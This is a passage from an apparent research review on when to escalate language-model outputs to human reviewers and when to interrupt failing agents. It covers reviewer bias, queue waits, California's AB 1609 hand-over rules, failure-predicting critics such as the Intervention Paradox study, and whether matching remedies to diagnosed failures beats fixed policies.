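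In another study, experts' diagnoses were much more likely to be wrong when a language model's diagnosis differed from theirs. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to recognise and explain diagnostic uncertainty. On 200 hospital cases, the model's diagnosis differed from 28 of the experts' 38 wrong diagnoses but only 14 of their 162 right ones. A second opinion on those 42 cases would have covered about three-quarters of the experts' errors. Working with the model did little to improve the experts' diagnostic accuracy, although it improved their recognition of uncertain cases by 10.7% and the accuracy of their diagnostic explanations by 14.6%. The experts were more accurate than the model, which suggests that it was better at locating their mistakes than at supplying the right diagnosis.

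### What weakens the person as a safeguard?

The Kenyan clinicians too often ignored good advice, but reviewers of escalated cases may instead accept a model's suggestion without checking it. According to the liver study, showing radiologists a model's results can bias them without their noticing, while senior radiologists may favour their own judgment. Suppose reviewers in the moderation example saw GPT-4o mini's label and accepted it unchecked half the time. They would correct only 50 of the 100 errors that reached them. If each review cost as much as before, the corrected total would rise from $123 to about $165, well above the cost of having no reviewers.

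CoDoC avoids this by withholding the model's opinion from the clinician. But the reviewer then starts from nothing, which takes longer and can lose information the system already has. For example, an employee may have told the policy assistant early in a conversation that they work three days a week. If the adviser receives only the last message, "so how many days do I get?", they have to ask again or risk giving the full-time figure. A hand-over should include the conversation, the documents the system found and the reason for escalating. The draft answer can stay hidden until the adviser has reached a view.

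People's accuracy also changes during a shift. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) point out that most work on learning to defer assumes an expert's reliability is fixed, although fatigue and bias make it vary. Their router uses the expert's results on recent cases to decide whether to send another. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech, it adapted to these changes better than earlier methods and improved the combined results of the model and the expert. The router needs prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, which is possible for some moderation decisions but not for a cancer that takes years to appear.

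### What if escalation exceeds the reviewers' capacity?

A queue can become long well before reviewers reach their limit. Suppose one adviser takes five minutes per case on average, and so can handle 12 an hour. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait in hours before the adviser starts on a case:

average wait = arrivals / (capacity × (capacity − arrivals))

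| Cases escalated per hour | Average wait | Share waiting more than 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 minutes | 11% |
| 9 | 15 minutes | 35% |
| 11 | 55 minutes | 71% |
| 15 | Keeps growing | Nearly all, before long |

If 15 cases arrive each hour, the backlog grows by about 3 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 24 people are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait two hours. A more sensitive trigger makes the wait longer, even if every extra case it escalates is at risk of a wrong answer.

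Escalating fewer cases can correct more mistakes when the adviser can't review them all. Suppose 15 cases arrive each hour: five pay disputes, five questions about old contracts and five about badly drafted rules. A review raises the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points for a pay dispute, 20 for an old contract and 3 for a badly drafted rule. If the adviser takes cases as they arrive and reviews 12 an hour, and the assistant returns its own answer to the other three, reviews add about 2.9 right answers an hour. If the router escalates only the pay disputes and four of the old-contract questions, reviews add 3.3, and the average wait is 15 minutes.

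A fixed confidence threshold can't make this adjustment. The router needs to rank cases by how much a review would improve them, and require a larger improvement as the queue grows. Under the expected-cost rule, the cost of a review includes the delay it causes for everyone behind it. Bachar and colleagues list fixed review costs as a limitation of their study. Some cases also lose value while they wait. An employee who needs an answer before a noon meeting may prefer a prompt refusal to a correct reply at two.

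### When does the law require a person?

Some businesses will soon have to provide a person whatever their router predicts. California's AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, covers customer service by businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a customer must be able to ask for a human agent during regular business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

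- connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes
- give them a specific appointment within one business day

It must also try to keep later waits to 15 minutes each and one hour in total. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law exempts consumer reporting agencies, some regulated utility services, and hospitals' communications about care and billing. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law.

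The statute has no starting date for these duties. California laws without one generally take effect on the following 1 January, and PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the date as 1 January 2027. Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the hand-over into their products, according to PYMNTS. It also reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes.

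The duty begins when the customer asks, whether or not the chatbot is likely to be wrong. A customer who gets a confident wrong answer about a refund has no reason to ask for a person, and one who does ask may have a question the chatbot would have answered correctly. Another California law, on food delivery, requires platforms to let customers promptly reach a person if automation can't resolve their problem, Restaurant Dive reports. That duty applies only after automation has failed, so it doesn't require predicting the failure either.

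The same staff will usually have to handle both requests for a person and cases escalated because of a predicted error. In the queue example, if five customers an hour ask for the adviser, the router can escalate only four more cases an hour before the average wait passes 15 minutes.

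## Does an accurate forecast of failure make it right to interrupt an agent?

A system that predicts an agent will fail can step in before the agent finishes its task by undoing an action, adding a warning or supplying fresh information. But the interruption may cause a failure when the agent would have succeeded if left alone.

### An accurate predictor that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that reads the steps an agent has taken and predicts whether the run will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from past runs, each labelled with the run's final outcome. On new tasks, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, higher than most published figures for factual questions.

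When the critic predicted a chance of failure above 60%, the system intervened. One version undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The other kept the action and added a message warning that it might lead to failure. Each run allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions. The researchers tested four settings, using each version with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones.

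The tests used 100 HotpotQA questions, 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, and 30 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and other tools. The table compares each agent's success rate when working alone with its best result in the four settings.

| Agent | HotpotQA: alone | HotpotQA: with critic | GAIA: alone | GAIA: with critic | ALFWorld: alone | ALFWorld: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
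| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 18.9% | 14.5% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 34.4% | 31.1% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

No agent improved on HotpotQA or GAIA, even though the best of four settings was picked with hindsight, which favours the critic. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points on one and 30 on the other. The largest gain, 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, was smaller than the roughly 4 points that a test of this size can reliably detect.

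In every run that the critic spoiled, the agent alone would have succeeded within its first two steps. For example, when asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen3-8B immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic flagged it, the agent started searching, the critic flagged the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1 on HotpotQA, the share of runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

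The critic seems to have been much less accurate in live use than its AUROC suggests. In one pass through the HotpotQA questions with Qwen3-8B, 78 of the 100 tasks had at least three interventions, although the agent alone got 58 right. So at least 36 of the tasks it could solve alone had three or more unnecessary interventions. This is possibly because the AUROC is calculated over individual steps, and long failing runs contribute more steps than short successful ones, so a critic can score well overall while often misjudging the first step of a run that would succeed.

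### When does interrupting help?

Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention. The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate, d, is the share of succeeding runs that it spoils. (In the earlier formula for retrieval, r was a share of all questions.) Then:

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive when pr is greater than d − pd, or p(r + d) is greater than d. Intervening therefore helps only if:

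p > d / (r + d)

The accuracy of the forecast doesn't appear in this condition. It matters only through its effect on r and d.

Vasudev and colleagues first ran a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-8B. The agent failed 89% of the time. Intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and spoiled about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). The failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, so the condition predicts a gain. In every 100 runs, intervening would rescue 10.7 and spoil 6.0, a net gain of 4.7 points. On the full set of tasks, undoing actions added only 1.1 or 2.1 points, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain but overestimated its size.

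Suppose an agent with the same r and d failed only 43% of the time. Intervening would rescue 5.2 of every 100 runs and spoil 31.9, reducing the agent's success rate from 57% to about 30%.

Qwen3-8B does fail 43% of the time on HotpotQA, but its recovery and disruption rates there were quite different. In the single pass described above, intervening rescued 7 of 42 failures (17%) and spoiled 11 of 58 successes (19%). That puts the threshold at 53%, and success fell by 4 points. A developer therefore has to measure both rates on the task in question, even for a familiar agent. (The paper also pools its counts for HotpotQA and GAIA, but these show more recoveries than disruptions for two agents that gained nothing on either test, so they are hard to rely on.)

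A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the threshold. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with 150 runs, of which 16 succeeded without help, and 9 of those 16 failed with it. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be between a third and three-quarters, which puts the threshold between about 73% and 87%. If an agent fails 80% of the time, we couldn't tell from such a pilot whether to intervene.

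Chance also inflates both r and d. An agent may fail a task once and succeed on the next attempt with no help, and a comparison of two separate runs counts that as a recovery. Chance recoveries and disruptions cancel out on average, so the net change is still a fair estimate.

### Would a better forecast help?

Vasudev and colleagues varied the trigger for undoing an action, using Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA.

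| When the system intervened | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57% |
| Critic's estimate above 60% | 51% |
| Critic's estimate above 70%, the best of six thresholds | 54% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49% |
| At random, on half of all steps | 42% |
| Only after the fifth step | 53% |

No trigger for intervening did as well as leaving the agent alone. Using the critic to decide when to intervene was barely better than intervening equally often at random, and waiting until after the fifth step did about as well as the critic's best threshold. But on ALFWorld, where intervening had helped, allowing only late interventions removed the gain.

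A critic with 23 times as many parameters had an AUROC of 0.91 with the same training settings and 0.93 at best, which is slightly below the small critic's score. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which came from only two benchmarks. They didn't test the larger critic in live runs.

They also estimated what a perfect forecast could achieve on HotpotQA by intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. In that case d is zero and the gain is pr. For comparison, they calculated the result of letting the agent finish two runs and always choosing the better one, which is best-of-n selection with n = 2 and a perfect checker.

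| Agent | Alone | Undoing actions with perfect foresight | Perfect choice between two finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Perfect foresight adds 4 to 8 points, compared with 7 to 11 for perfect choice. It still leaves more than four-fifths of each agent's failures, because undoing an action and trying again rarely fixes them. A better intervention might add more than 4 to 8 points, but a better predictor can't, because that gain already assumes perfect foresight.

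Choosing between finished runs is also safer when the choice is imperfect. Qwen3-8B's gain of 11 points implies that two runs have different outcomes on about 22 tasks in 100. A selector that chose correctly in 85% of those cases would match perfect foresight, and any selector better than chance would help on average. That may still be hard, since in a very small test the critic chose the successful run 64% of the time for GLM-4.7 but only 25% of the time for Qwen3-8B.

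A second run also takes as much compute as the first, and the system can discard a run only if the agent's actions had no lasting effect. If an action can't be undone, intervening beforehand may be the only option.

### How often do agents correct themselves?

An agent can make an error partway through a run and still succeed. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and office software. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without help.

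| Agent and tasks | Errors corrected without help |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer tasks | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, computer tasks | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, computer tasks | 60.9% |
| GPT-5, web tasks | 32.8% |

On computer tasks, agents made half of their corrections within two steps, although the slowest took 78. A system that intervened at every error would therefore often interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself. But correcting only some errors usually isn't enough to finish the task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they corrected every error, 18% of those on which they corrected only some, and 21% of those on which they corrected none.

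Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, to identify the errors that will persist. It works as follows:

1. It takes the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.
2. Several classifiers trained on past errors estimate the chance that this one will persist. Some use text, some use images and some use both.
3. A language model reads the same material and gives a yes-or-no verdict.
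4. A final classifier combines these results. The weight it gives each estimate depends on the verdict, and it also takes account of which agent made the error.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF found 64% of the errors that persisted, and 72% of its warnings were correct. Asking a language model found 57% of them, and 72% of those warnings were also correct. ReCoF's advantage was larger for the other two agents, but the whole test covered only 238 errors.

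The researchers carried out no interventions, so they didn't test whether acting on these predictions helps. They also gave ReCoF the location of each error, which a working system would have to find. And if the agent can't correct an error, an intervention may not be able to either.

### Can a better intervention escape the limit?

An intervention can improve by spoiling fewer runs that would succeed or by rescuing more that would fail. In *UPAIR*, Yan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report both improvements for reasoning models, which took no outside actions in these tests. Their method gives the reasoning so far to a small second model and measures how unsettled the answer is by the spread of that model's probabilities over possible answers. It also uses the reasoning model's own activations to check whether the reasoning is still developing.

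If the answer is unsettled and the activations have almost stopped changing, UPAIR treats the reasoning as stuck and adjusts the probabilities of words that prompt the model to reconsider. If the answer is settled and the activations have stopped changing, it can end the reasoning once the model has a complete answer. Otherwise, it does not intervene.

UPAIR raised accuracy in all 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks, by 1.2 to 16.7 points and by about 4.8 on average. The largest gain was for QwQ-32B on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a maths competition. The model got 15 right on its own. Applying the same adjustment to every question corrected 2 wrong answers but made 5 right answers wrong, whereas UPAIR corrected 5 and made none wrong.

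These counts support careful targeting, but they come from only 30 questions and from the combination with the largest gain. It is also unclear how selective the method is, because the paper gives two sets of figures for what appears to be the same configuration. In one place, it reports that UPAIR identified as stuck 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and only 5% of those that would have been right. In another, it gives 82% and 33%.

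*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it started two continuations from the same point and removed randomness from the model's choices. The study gave an ALFWorld agent outdated or missing information about its surroundings, then tested a refresh, which makes the agent look again. Across 106 tasks, an immediate refresh rescued 17 runs and spoiled 10 when the information was two steps out of date. When the information was correct, a refresh rescued 2 and spoiled 6.

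Their router estimates the chance of success without a refresh, p₀, and with one, p₁. It then calculates a score that counts possible harm twice:

score = (1 − p₀)p₁ − 2p₀(1 − p₁)

If a refresh would raise the chance of success from 50% to 60%, the score is 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1, so the router does nothing. The router also requires strong evidence that the agent's information is wrong before it intervenes. In 300 test runs, it turned 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%.

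The table gives the rates implied by these counts, with the ALFWorld pilot for comparison.

| Intervention | Failure rate alone | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Failure rate needed to benefit | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing actions, ALFWorld pilot (Vasudev and colleagues) | 89% | 12% | 56% | 82% | +4.7 |
| Adjusting every answer, AIME 2025 (Yan and colleagues) | 50% | 13% | 33% | 71% | −10.0 |
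| UPAIR, AIME 2025 (Yan and colleagues) | 50% | 33% | 0% | 0% | +16.7 |
| Selective refresh, ALFWorld (Xiao and colleagues) | 30% | 12% | 1% | 7% | +3.0 |

The selective refresh rescued about the same share of failures as undoing actions did in the pilot. It could help a much more reliable agent because it spoiled almost no runs. The agents and errors differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of better targeting. It is also unclear whether the router gained much by predicting the benefit of a refresh in addition to detecting bad information. A simpler rule that only detected bad information, and intervened about as often, rescued 6 runs and spoiled none. The one-point difference between the router and this rule could be chance.

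The content of an intervention affects how many runs it rescues. *The Intervention Paradox* used a generic warning, which did not tell the agent what was wrong. In tests on coding agents, *RIPPLE* (2026) found that a specific diagnosis with a suggested direction raised recovery by 23.1 points, while a generic critique of the same length raised it by 2.2. A critique that suggested the wrong direction lowered recovery by 14.2 points, so specific advice helps only if the diagnosis is right. Delay lowered recovery by 16.9 points, which is a reason not to wait too long for an agent to correct itself.

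Good advice also fails if the agent can't carry it out. In *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026), telling an agent what its task required lowered its success rate by 0.75 points, partly because the agent attempted more actions that were impossible at that moment. When the system also cut the agent's list of actions to the 12 most promising, success reached 82%, compared with 40% for the original agent. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) likewise finds that feedback helps only if it shows the model the error and the model acts on the feedback.

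*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines specific advice with a check on whether the agent needs any. When the system finds signs of trouble in the last few steps, such as repeated actions, it offers up to five lessons from similar failures that agents overcame. The researchers took 200 points at which the system would step in and continued each run with and without its advice. The run with advice scored higher in 74 cases, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

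On an online shopping test, advice raised the average reward only when the system first checked for a problem. The reward was 0.17 without help, 0.47 with the full system, and 0.14 when the system gave advice at regular intervals whether or not it had detected a problem. The unaided agent did badly on this test, and the condition predicts that intervening can help most in such cases.

Gentler interventions may do less harm, but their benefits can be small. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that checks coding agents at regular intervals and adds corrective advice without pausing them. A language model judged that the agent had recovered in 91% of runs with a single intervention. But in a 15-day trial on live traffic, the share of tool calls that failed fell only from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often.

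The trial averages include sessions in which the agent needed no advice, so they understate the effect in sessions where the system intervened. But the 91% figure has no comparison group and includes agents that would have recovered anyway, some of which had already corrected themselves before the advice arrived.

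## Does matching the remedy to the predicted failure beat one fixed policy?

Jin, Du and colleagues tested this in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, a study of nearly 0.9 million agent runs. They found that the kind of failure indicates which remedies are likely to work. But a router that predicted the kind of failure and chose a matching remedy did worse than one good configuration used for every task.

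### How the study worked

The researchers used 1,872 tasks from nine benchmarks, including factual questions, questions about supplied passages, spreadsheet editing, programming and workplace procedures. They varied four parts of the system:

- **Model:** Qwen3.5-9B (a small open model), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Skill:** written instructions added to the prompt. The choices were no skill or one of three sets of instructions.
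- **Harness:** the software around the model, which gives it the task, carries out its actions and returns the results.
- **Budget:** limits on tokens, turns and time.

They ran each combination three times and compared runs that differed in only one part. The harness had four levels, each adding something to the one before.

| Harness | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Nothing beyond the benchmark's own prompt |
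| Answer format | A standard format for answers or tool use, with guidance on which actions the system allows |
| Error feedback | Reports of errors, with up to three more tries |
| Revision | One chance to revise the finished work, without learning whether it was right |

How much a skill helped often depended on the model and the harness. An 18-word skill that asked for the shortest possible answer raised Qwen's score on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, by 66.2 points with the minimal harness. With a harness that gave error feedback, it added only 2.2 points, because that harness already made the model answer in the right format. Another skill, developed using Qwen, reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HotpotQA questions with supplied passages from 62.0% to 13.6% because it led the model to fill the answer field with a worksheet. A rule that matches remedies to failures may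 therefore stop working when the developer changes the model or the harness.

### Does the kind of failure point to the remedy?

To test matching, the researchers took tasks that Qwen had failed with no skill and the answer-format harness. They labelled the cause of each failure before looking at the results of any remedy, and decided in advance which remedy should suit each cause:

- a skill for procedural failures, such as skipping a required step
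- error feedback for execution failures, such as a tool call that crashes or an answer in the wrong format
- a stronger model for capability failures, such as a missing fact

The table gives each remedy's success rate on 748 failures, with the matched remedy in bold.

| Failure | Number | Run again | Skill | Error feedback | Larger budget | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 53 | 9.4% | **20.8%** | 9.4% | 3.8% | 37.7% |
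| Execution | 428 | 4.3% | 18.4% | **33.5%** | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Capability | 267 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% | **65.5%** |

On capability failures, the stronger model did 64.5 points better than the average of a skill, error feedback and a larger budget. On execution failures, error feedback did 9.6 points better than the average of the alternatives. On procedural failures, the skill did 3.8 points better, which could be chance.

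Calling GPT-5.6 Sol for every failure would have corrected more than matching did, because it corrected the most failures of every kind. Comparing the matched remedy with an average of the others therefore makes matching look better than it is. Matching is useful mainly when the stronger model is too expensive or unavailable. Among the remedies that kept Qwen, a skill worked best on procedural failures and error feedback worked best on execution failures, but none of them corrected more than 1.5% of capability failures.

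The evidence on capability failures is also narrow, because all 267 came from SimpleQA. It shows that a model with more factual knowledge answers more factual questions, but shows little about failures of reasoning. When the researchers simulated the labelling errors they had found in spot checks, the advantage for capability failures fell to 34.8 points, while the advantage for execution failures stayed at about 10.

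The researchers labelled only 56.5% of failures across the four models, and then excluded a maths benchmark because a second model didn't reproduce that benchmark's labels. Error feedback corrected 5.4% of the unlabelled failures, compared with 16.8% of the labelled ones.

A missing fact doesn't always require a stronger model. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Qwen different kinds of help with 300 SimpleQA questions.

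| Help given | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 263 |
| A skill containing 90 other questions and their answers | 6.3% | 251 |
| An instruction to say "I don't know" and state a search query when unable to recall the fact | 2.0% | 45 |
| The same instruction, with search results on request | 60.0% | 54 |
| Search results with every question | 72.0% | 34 |

The fixed policy of searching every time did best. Qwen got 5% right without help, so a perfect router could have beaten searching every time by at most 5 points. Search was also unusually easy in this test because it covered only the pages that the benchmark cites as sources for its answers. With open web search, both search policies would probably score lower.

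### Why did the routers do worse?

Jin and colleagues tested two routers that read each task and chose a configuration for Qwen. One predicted the best configuration directly, while the other predicted the kind of failure and then chose a configuration to match. Both fixed policies used a skill called Trace2Skill, which on most benchmarks was a short set of human-written instructions.

| Policy | Score | Tokens per task |
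|---|---|---|
| Trace2Skill and the answer-format harness for every task | 39.0% | 2,854 |
| Router that predicts the best configuration | 39.4% | 3,621 |
| Router that predicts the kind of failure | 40.1% | 4,264 |
| Trace2Skill and error feedback for every task | 45.3% | 4,070 |
| Best configuration for each task, chosen with hindsight | 49.2% | 2,359 |

The last row is an oracle, a policy that uses results no real router would have. The researchers chose its configurations using one run of each task and scored them on the other two, so that lucky runs wouldn't inflate the result. The oracle beat the best fixed policy by only 4 points, so the routers could make few mistakes before losing that advantage. Predicting the kind of failure is also hard, as ConfuseBench showed.

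The test was hard for the routers because they had to work on benchmark families absent from their training data and couldn't choose a stronger model, the remedy with the clearest match to a predicted failure. A router trained on a service's own tasks, with more models to choose from, might do better. The results also come from replaying stored runs, so the study hasn't yet tested any router live.

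Letting the model try the task first can give a router more information, but the attempt uses extra tokens. One such router ran each task with the answer-format harness and then decided whether to start again with error feedback. It scored 49.3% on its set of tasks, while using error feedback from the start scored 51.0% and needed a quarter fewer tokens.

Better forecasts didn't solve this problem. Qwen's behavior in earlier runs predicted which failures error feedback would fix, with an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.796 when using only the benchmark's identity. Yet even repeating every failed task with error feedback scored 42.1%, against 41.6% for using it from the start, and took 68% more tokens. That policy also assumed the system could tell which runs had failed.

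The researchers tried passing a task to a stronger model only when Qwen's run with error feedback ended in a visible problem, such as an unresolved error, a refusal or an overlong answer. At least 98% of the runs flagged this way were real failures, but 89% of failures were not flagged. The flagged tasks were also harder for the stronger models, which solved 22–23% of them, compared with 32–45% of the unflagged failures.

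Together, these figures mean there is very little to gain. In every 100 tasks, Qwen fails about 52, the system flags about 6, and the stronger model solves one or two of the flagged tasks.

| Policy with GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen for every task | 47.5% |
| Pass on random tasks, as many as the system flags | 48.3% |
| Pass on the flagged tasks | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for every task | 60.0% |
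| Pass on exactly the tasks Qwen fails | 70.4% |

The last row shows how much could be gained from better detection, even with no diagnosis and only one remedy. The trigger used only visible signs of trouble. Probes or agreement among samples might catch some of the silent failures, but the study didn't test them as triggers.

Error feedback has the same weakness, because the harness can report only errors that it detects. On SQuAD, the feedback rescued 76.9% of Qwen's failures that had left an error signal and 1.3% of those that hadn't. In one workplace task, the agent made a payment that the rules didn't allow, but it went through without an error, so the harness had nothing to report.

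The researchers compared one skill, one form of error feedback, one larger budget and one different model on the same failure. None of the four succeeded in 59.7% of these comparisons. In those cases, a correct diagnosis would have helped only if the system had another remedy, such as abstaining or escalating to a person.

### Choosing once for each kind of work

A much simpler method did help. Jin and colleagues ran Qwen and a stronger model on 20 tasks with known answers from each benchmark. They used the stronger model for the whole benchmark if it scored higher on those tasks, and otherwise kept Qwen. This pilot doesn't predict failures or diagnose their causes. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks for each of the four skill settings.

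| Stronger model | Qwen always | Stronger model always | Choice from 20 tasks | Best choice with hindsight | Saving against stronger model always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3 | 53.5 | 57.4 | 58.1 | 36% |

The pilot works because the stronger model isn't always better. It was the better choice in only 11 to 16 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and skill, depending on the model. Twenty tasks were usually enough to find the exceptions, and a wrong choice does little harm when the two models score about the same.

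Part of the pilot's gain comes from avoiding a bad skill. With the skill that made GPT-5.6 Sol fill in worksheets, Qwen scored 47.9 on the HotpotQA questions and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2. Avoiding that combination accounts for about 1.8 points of the pilot's 3.9-point gain over always using GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who had tested the skill on the new model would have dropped it anyway. With Trace2Skill and no pilot, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.0 on the same five benchmarks, higher than the pilot's average across all four skill settings.

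The savings are also somewhat overstated because they exclude the cost of labelling the 20 tasks and running Qwen. The pilot was less useful for choosing a harness. A developer could use error feedback everywhere, since it was rarely worse than the answer-format harness.

*MetaRoute-Bench* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a small advantage for choosing steps separately for each task. Its router, which picks steps such as running code, using a tool or checking the result, succeeded on 79.4% of tasks, compared with 76.7% for a fixed set of steps for each type of work, and cost 4.7% more. But the test was a simulation using 180 invented task profiles. The router received scores for how much each task needed each step, so it didn't have to predict them. It could also retry a failed step, which the fixed policy couldn't. Without retries, it succeeded on 78.3% of tasks, a lead of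 1.6 points that could be due to chance.

### Does routing on the diagnosis explain the gains in other systems?

A system with a router may beat a simpler one only because it has more attempts, more information or a better set of remedies. To isolate the value of matching, researchers can give two systems the same remedies and let only one use the diagnosis.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) reports a test of this kind. Llama 3.3 70B predicted whether deaths in an armed conflict would rise by more than 30% over the next two weeks. After its first forecast, the model diagnosed one of seven states, either confidence or one of six types of uncertainty. Each state had its own response. For example, if sources conflicted, the model compared them one by one. If old and new evidence disagreed, it gave more weight to the new evidence. If it was confident, it kept its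 forecast.

They compared the full system with five simpler versions on 310 cases from five countries, 65 of which escalated. The F1 score combines the share of escalations the model predicted with the share of its warnings that were right.

| After the first forecast | F1 | Escalations predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No further step | 0.278 | 38.5% |
| Free reflection | 0.297 | 50.8% |
| Reflection with diagnostic questions | 0.296 | 50.8% |
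| Diagnosis of the type, but the same response to every uncertain case | 0.304 | 50.8% |
| Response to a type chosen at random | 0.338 | 58.5% |
| Response to the diagnosed type | 0.379 | 67.7% |

Naming the type of uncertainty had no effect by itself. Assigning the type at random still produced about half of the improvement over ordinary reflection, and the remaining 0.041 could easily be chance (p = 0.71). With GPT-4o, random types scored slightly higher than diagnosed ones (0.345 against 0.328). On 12 other countries, the full system scored 0.280 and ordinary reflection 0.290.

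The scores are low. A forecaster that predicted escalation in every case would have an F1 of 0.347, higher than every version except the full system. About 26% of the full system's warnings were right, compared with 22% for the first forecast alone. Much of its gain therefore came from predicting escalation more often.

Nemkova and Indukuri also didn't test a fixed policy of exploring alternative forecasts in every case. The model diagnosed uncertainty between several plausible forecasts in about three-quarters of cases, so exploring alternatives was already its usual response. The full system may have done better because exploring alternatives helps whether or not it matches the diagnosis.

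### A research agent that diagnoses failed experiments

Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, applied failure diagnosis to SAGE, an agent that designs experiments, runs them and writes papers. When an experiment fails, SAGE works as follows:

1. If the experiment produced no measurements, SAGE repairs the code.
2. Otherwise, a language model proposes three to five explanations and cites evidence for each from the failed run.
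3. A separate critic rates how serious each problem is and decides whether it lies in the method or in the design of the experiment.
4. A fixed rule uses the most serious explanation to choose a response, such as revising the method, redesigning the experiment or abandoning the hypothesis.

SAGE produced usable measurements on 11 of 12 research topics, compared with 5 for the same agent without this diagnosis. Faults in the surrounding software caused two of the other agent's failures. Excluding those topics, SAGE succeeded on 9 of 10 and the other agent on 5. Three researchers who didn't know which system had written each paper also rated SAGE's papers higher on six machine-learning topics, at 5.67 out of 10 compared with 3.00.

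The comparison doesn't show that matching caused this large gain. SAGE had several responses and often made three or more attempts, while the other agent had only a general instruction to refine the experiment and used it at most twice. On five topics, the first problem SAGE found was a program with no starting point, which a simple check of the code could detect.

Ma and colleagues also tested SAGE with parts of the diagnosis removed. Scores for the finished papers ranged from 5 to 8 out of 10 with the full system, from 3 to 7 with only one explanation per failure, and from 0 to 6 with only the code repair. These ranges suggest that diagnosis helps, but all the scores come from one language-model judge, and the paper reports no averages for these versions. The range for the full system also conflicts with the paper's list of scores, which includes a 4. Ma and colleagues did not test a version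 with the same responses and number of attempts as SAGE that chose the responses at random or in a fixed order. A fixed order, such as a code repair, then a new method, then a new design, might have recovered many of the same experiments.

### Gains on some failures, or from choosing when to act

Routing can help with one group of failures and still bring no overall gain. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,423 problems in maths, science and code that small reasoning models had failed at least once. The simplest remedy was to try again. The others made the model's word choice more random at one point in its reasoning, or blended in predictions from an earlier version of the model. A router used patterns in the token probabilities of the failed attempts to choose among the remedies other than retrying.

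The router succeeded 37.3% of the time and trying again succeeded 37.2% of the time, but the router used about 40% more computation. On the 37% of problems where trying again usually failed and another remedy did better, the router raised the success rate from 16.3% to 28.5%. On the other problems, it lowered the rate by 7.2 points, which cancelled the gain.

The researchers could identify the first group only after testing every remedy, so in practice no one could tell in advance which problems to use the router on. Any alternative would also tend to look good in a group chosen because trying again did badly there. The router's most obvious fault was that it never selected a retry, even though a retry was enough for 43% of the problems. Picking the best remedy for each problem with hindsight would have succeeded 51.4% of the time, so a better router could still improve results a lot.

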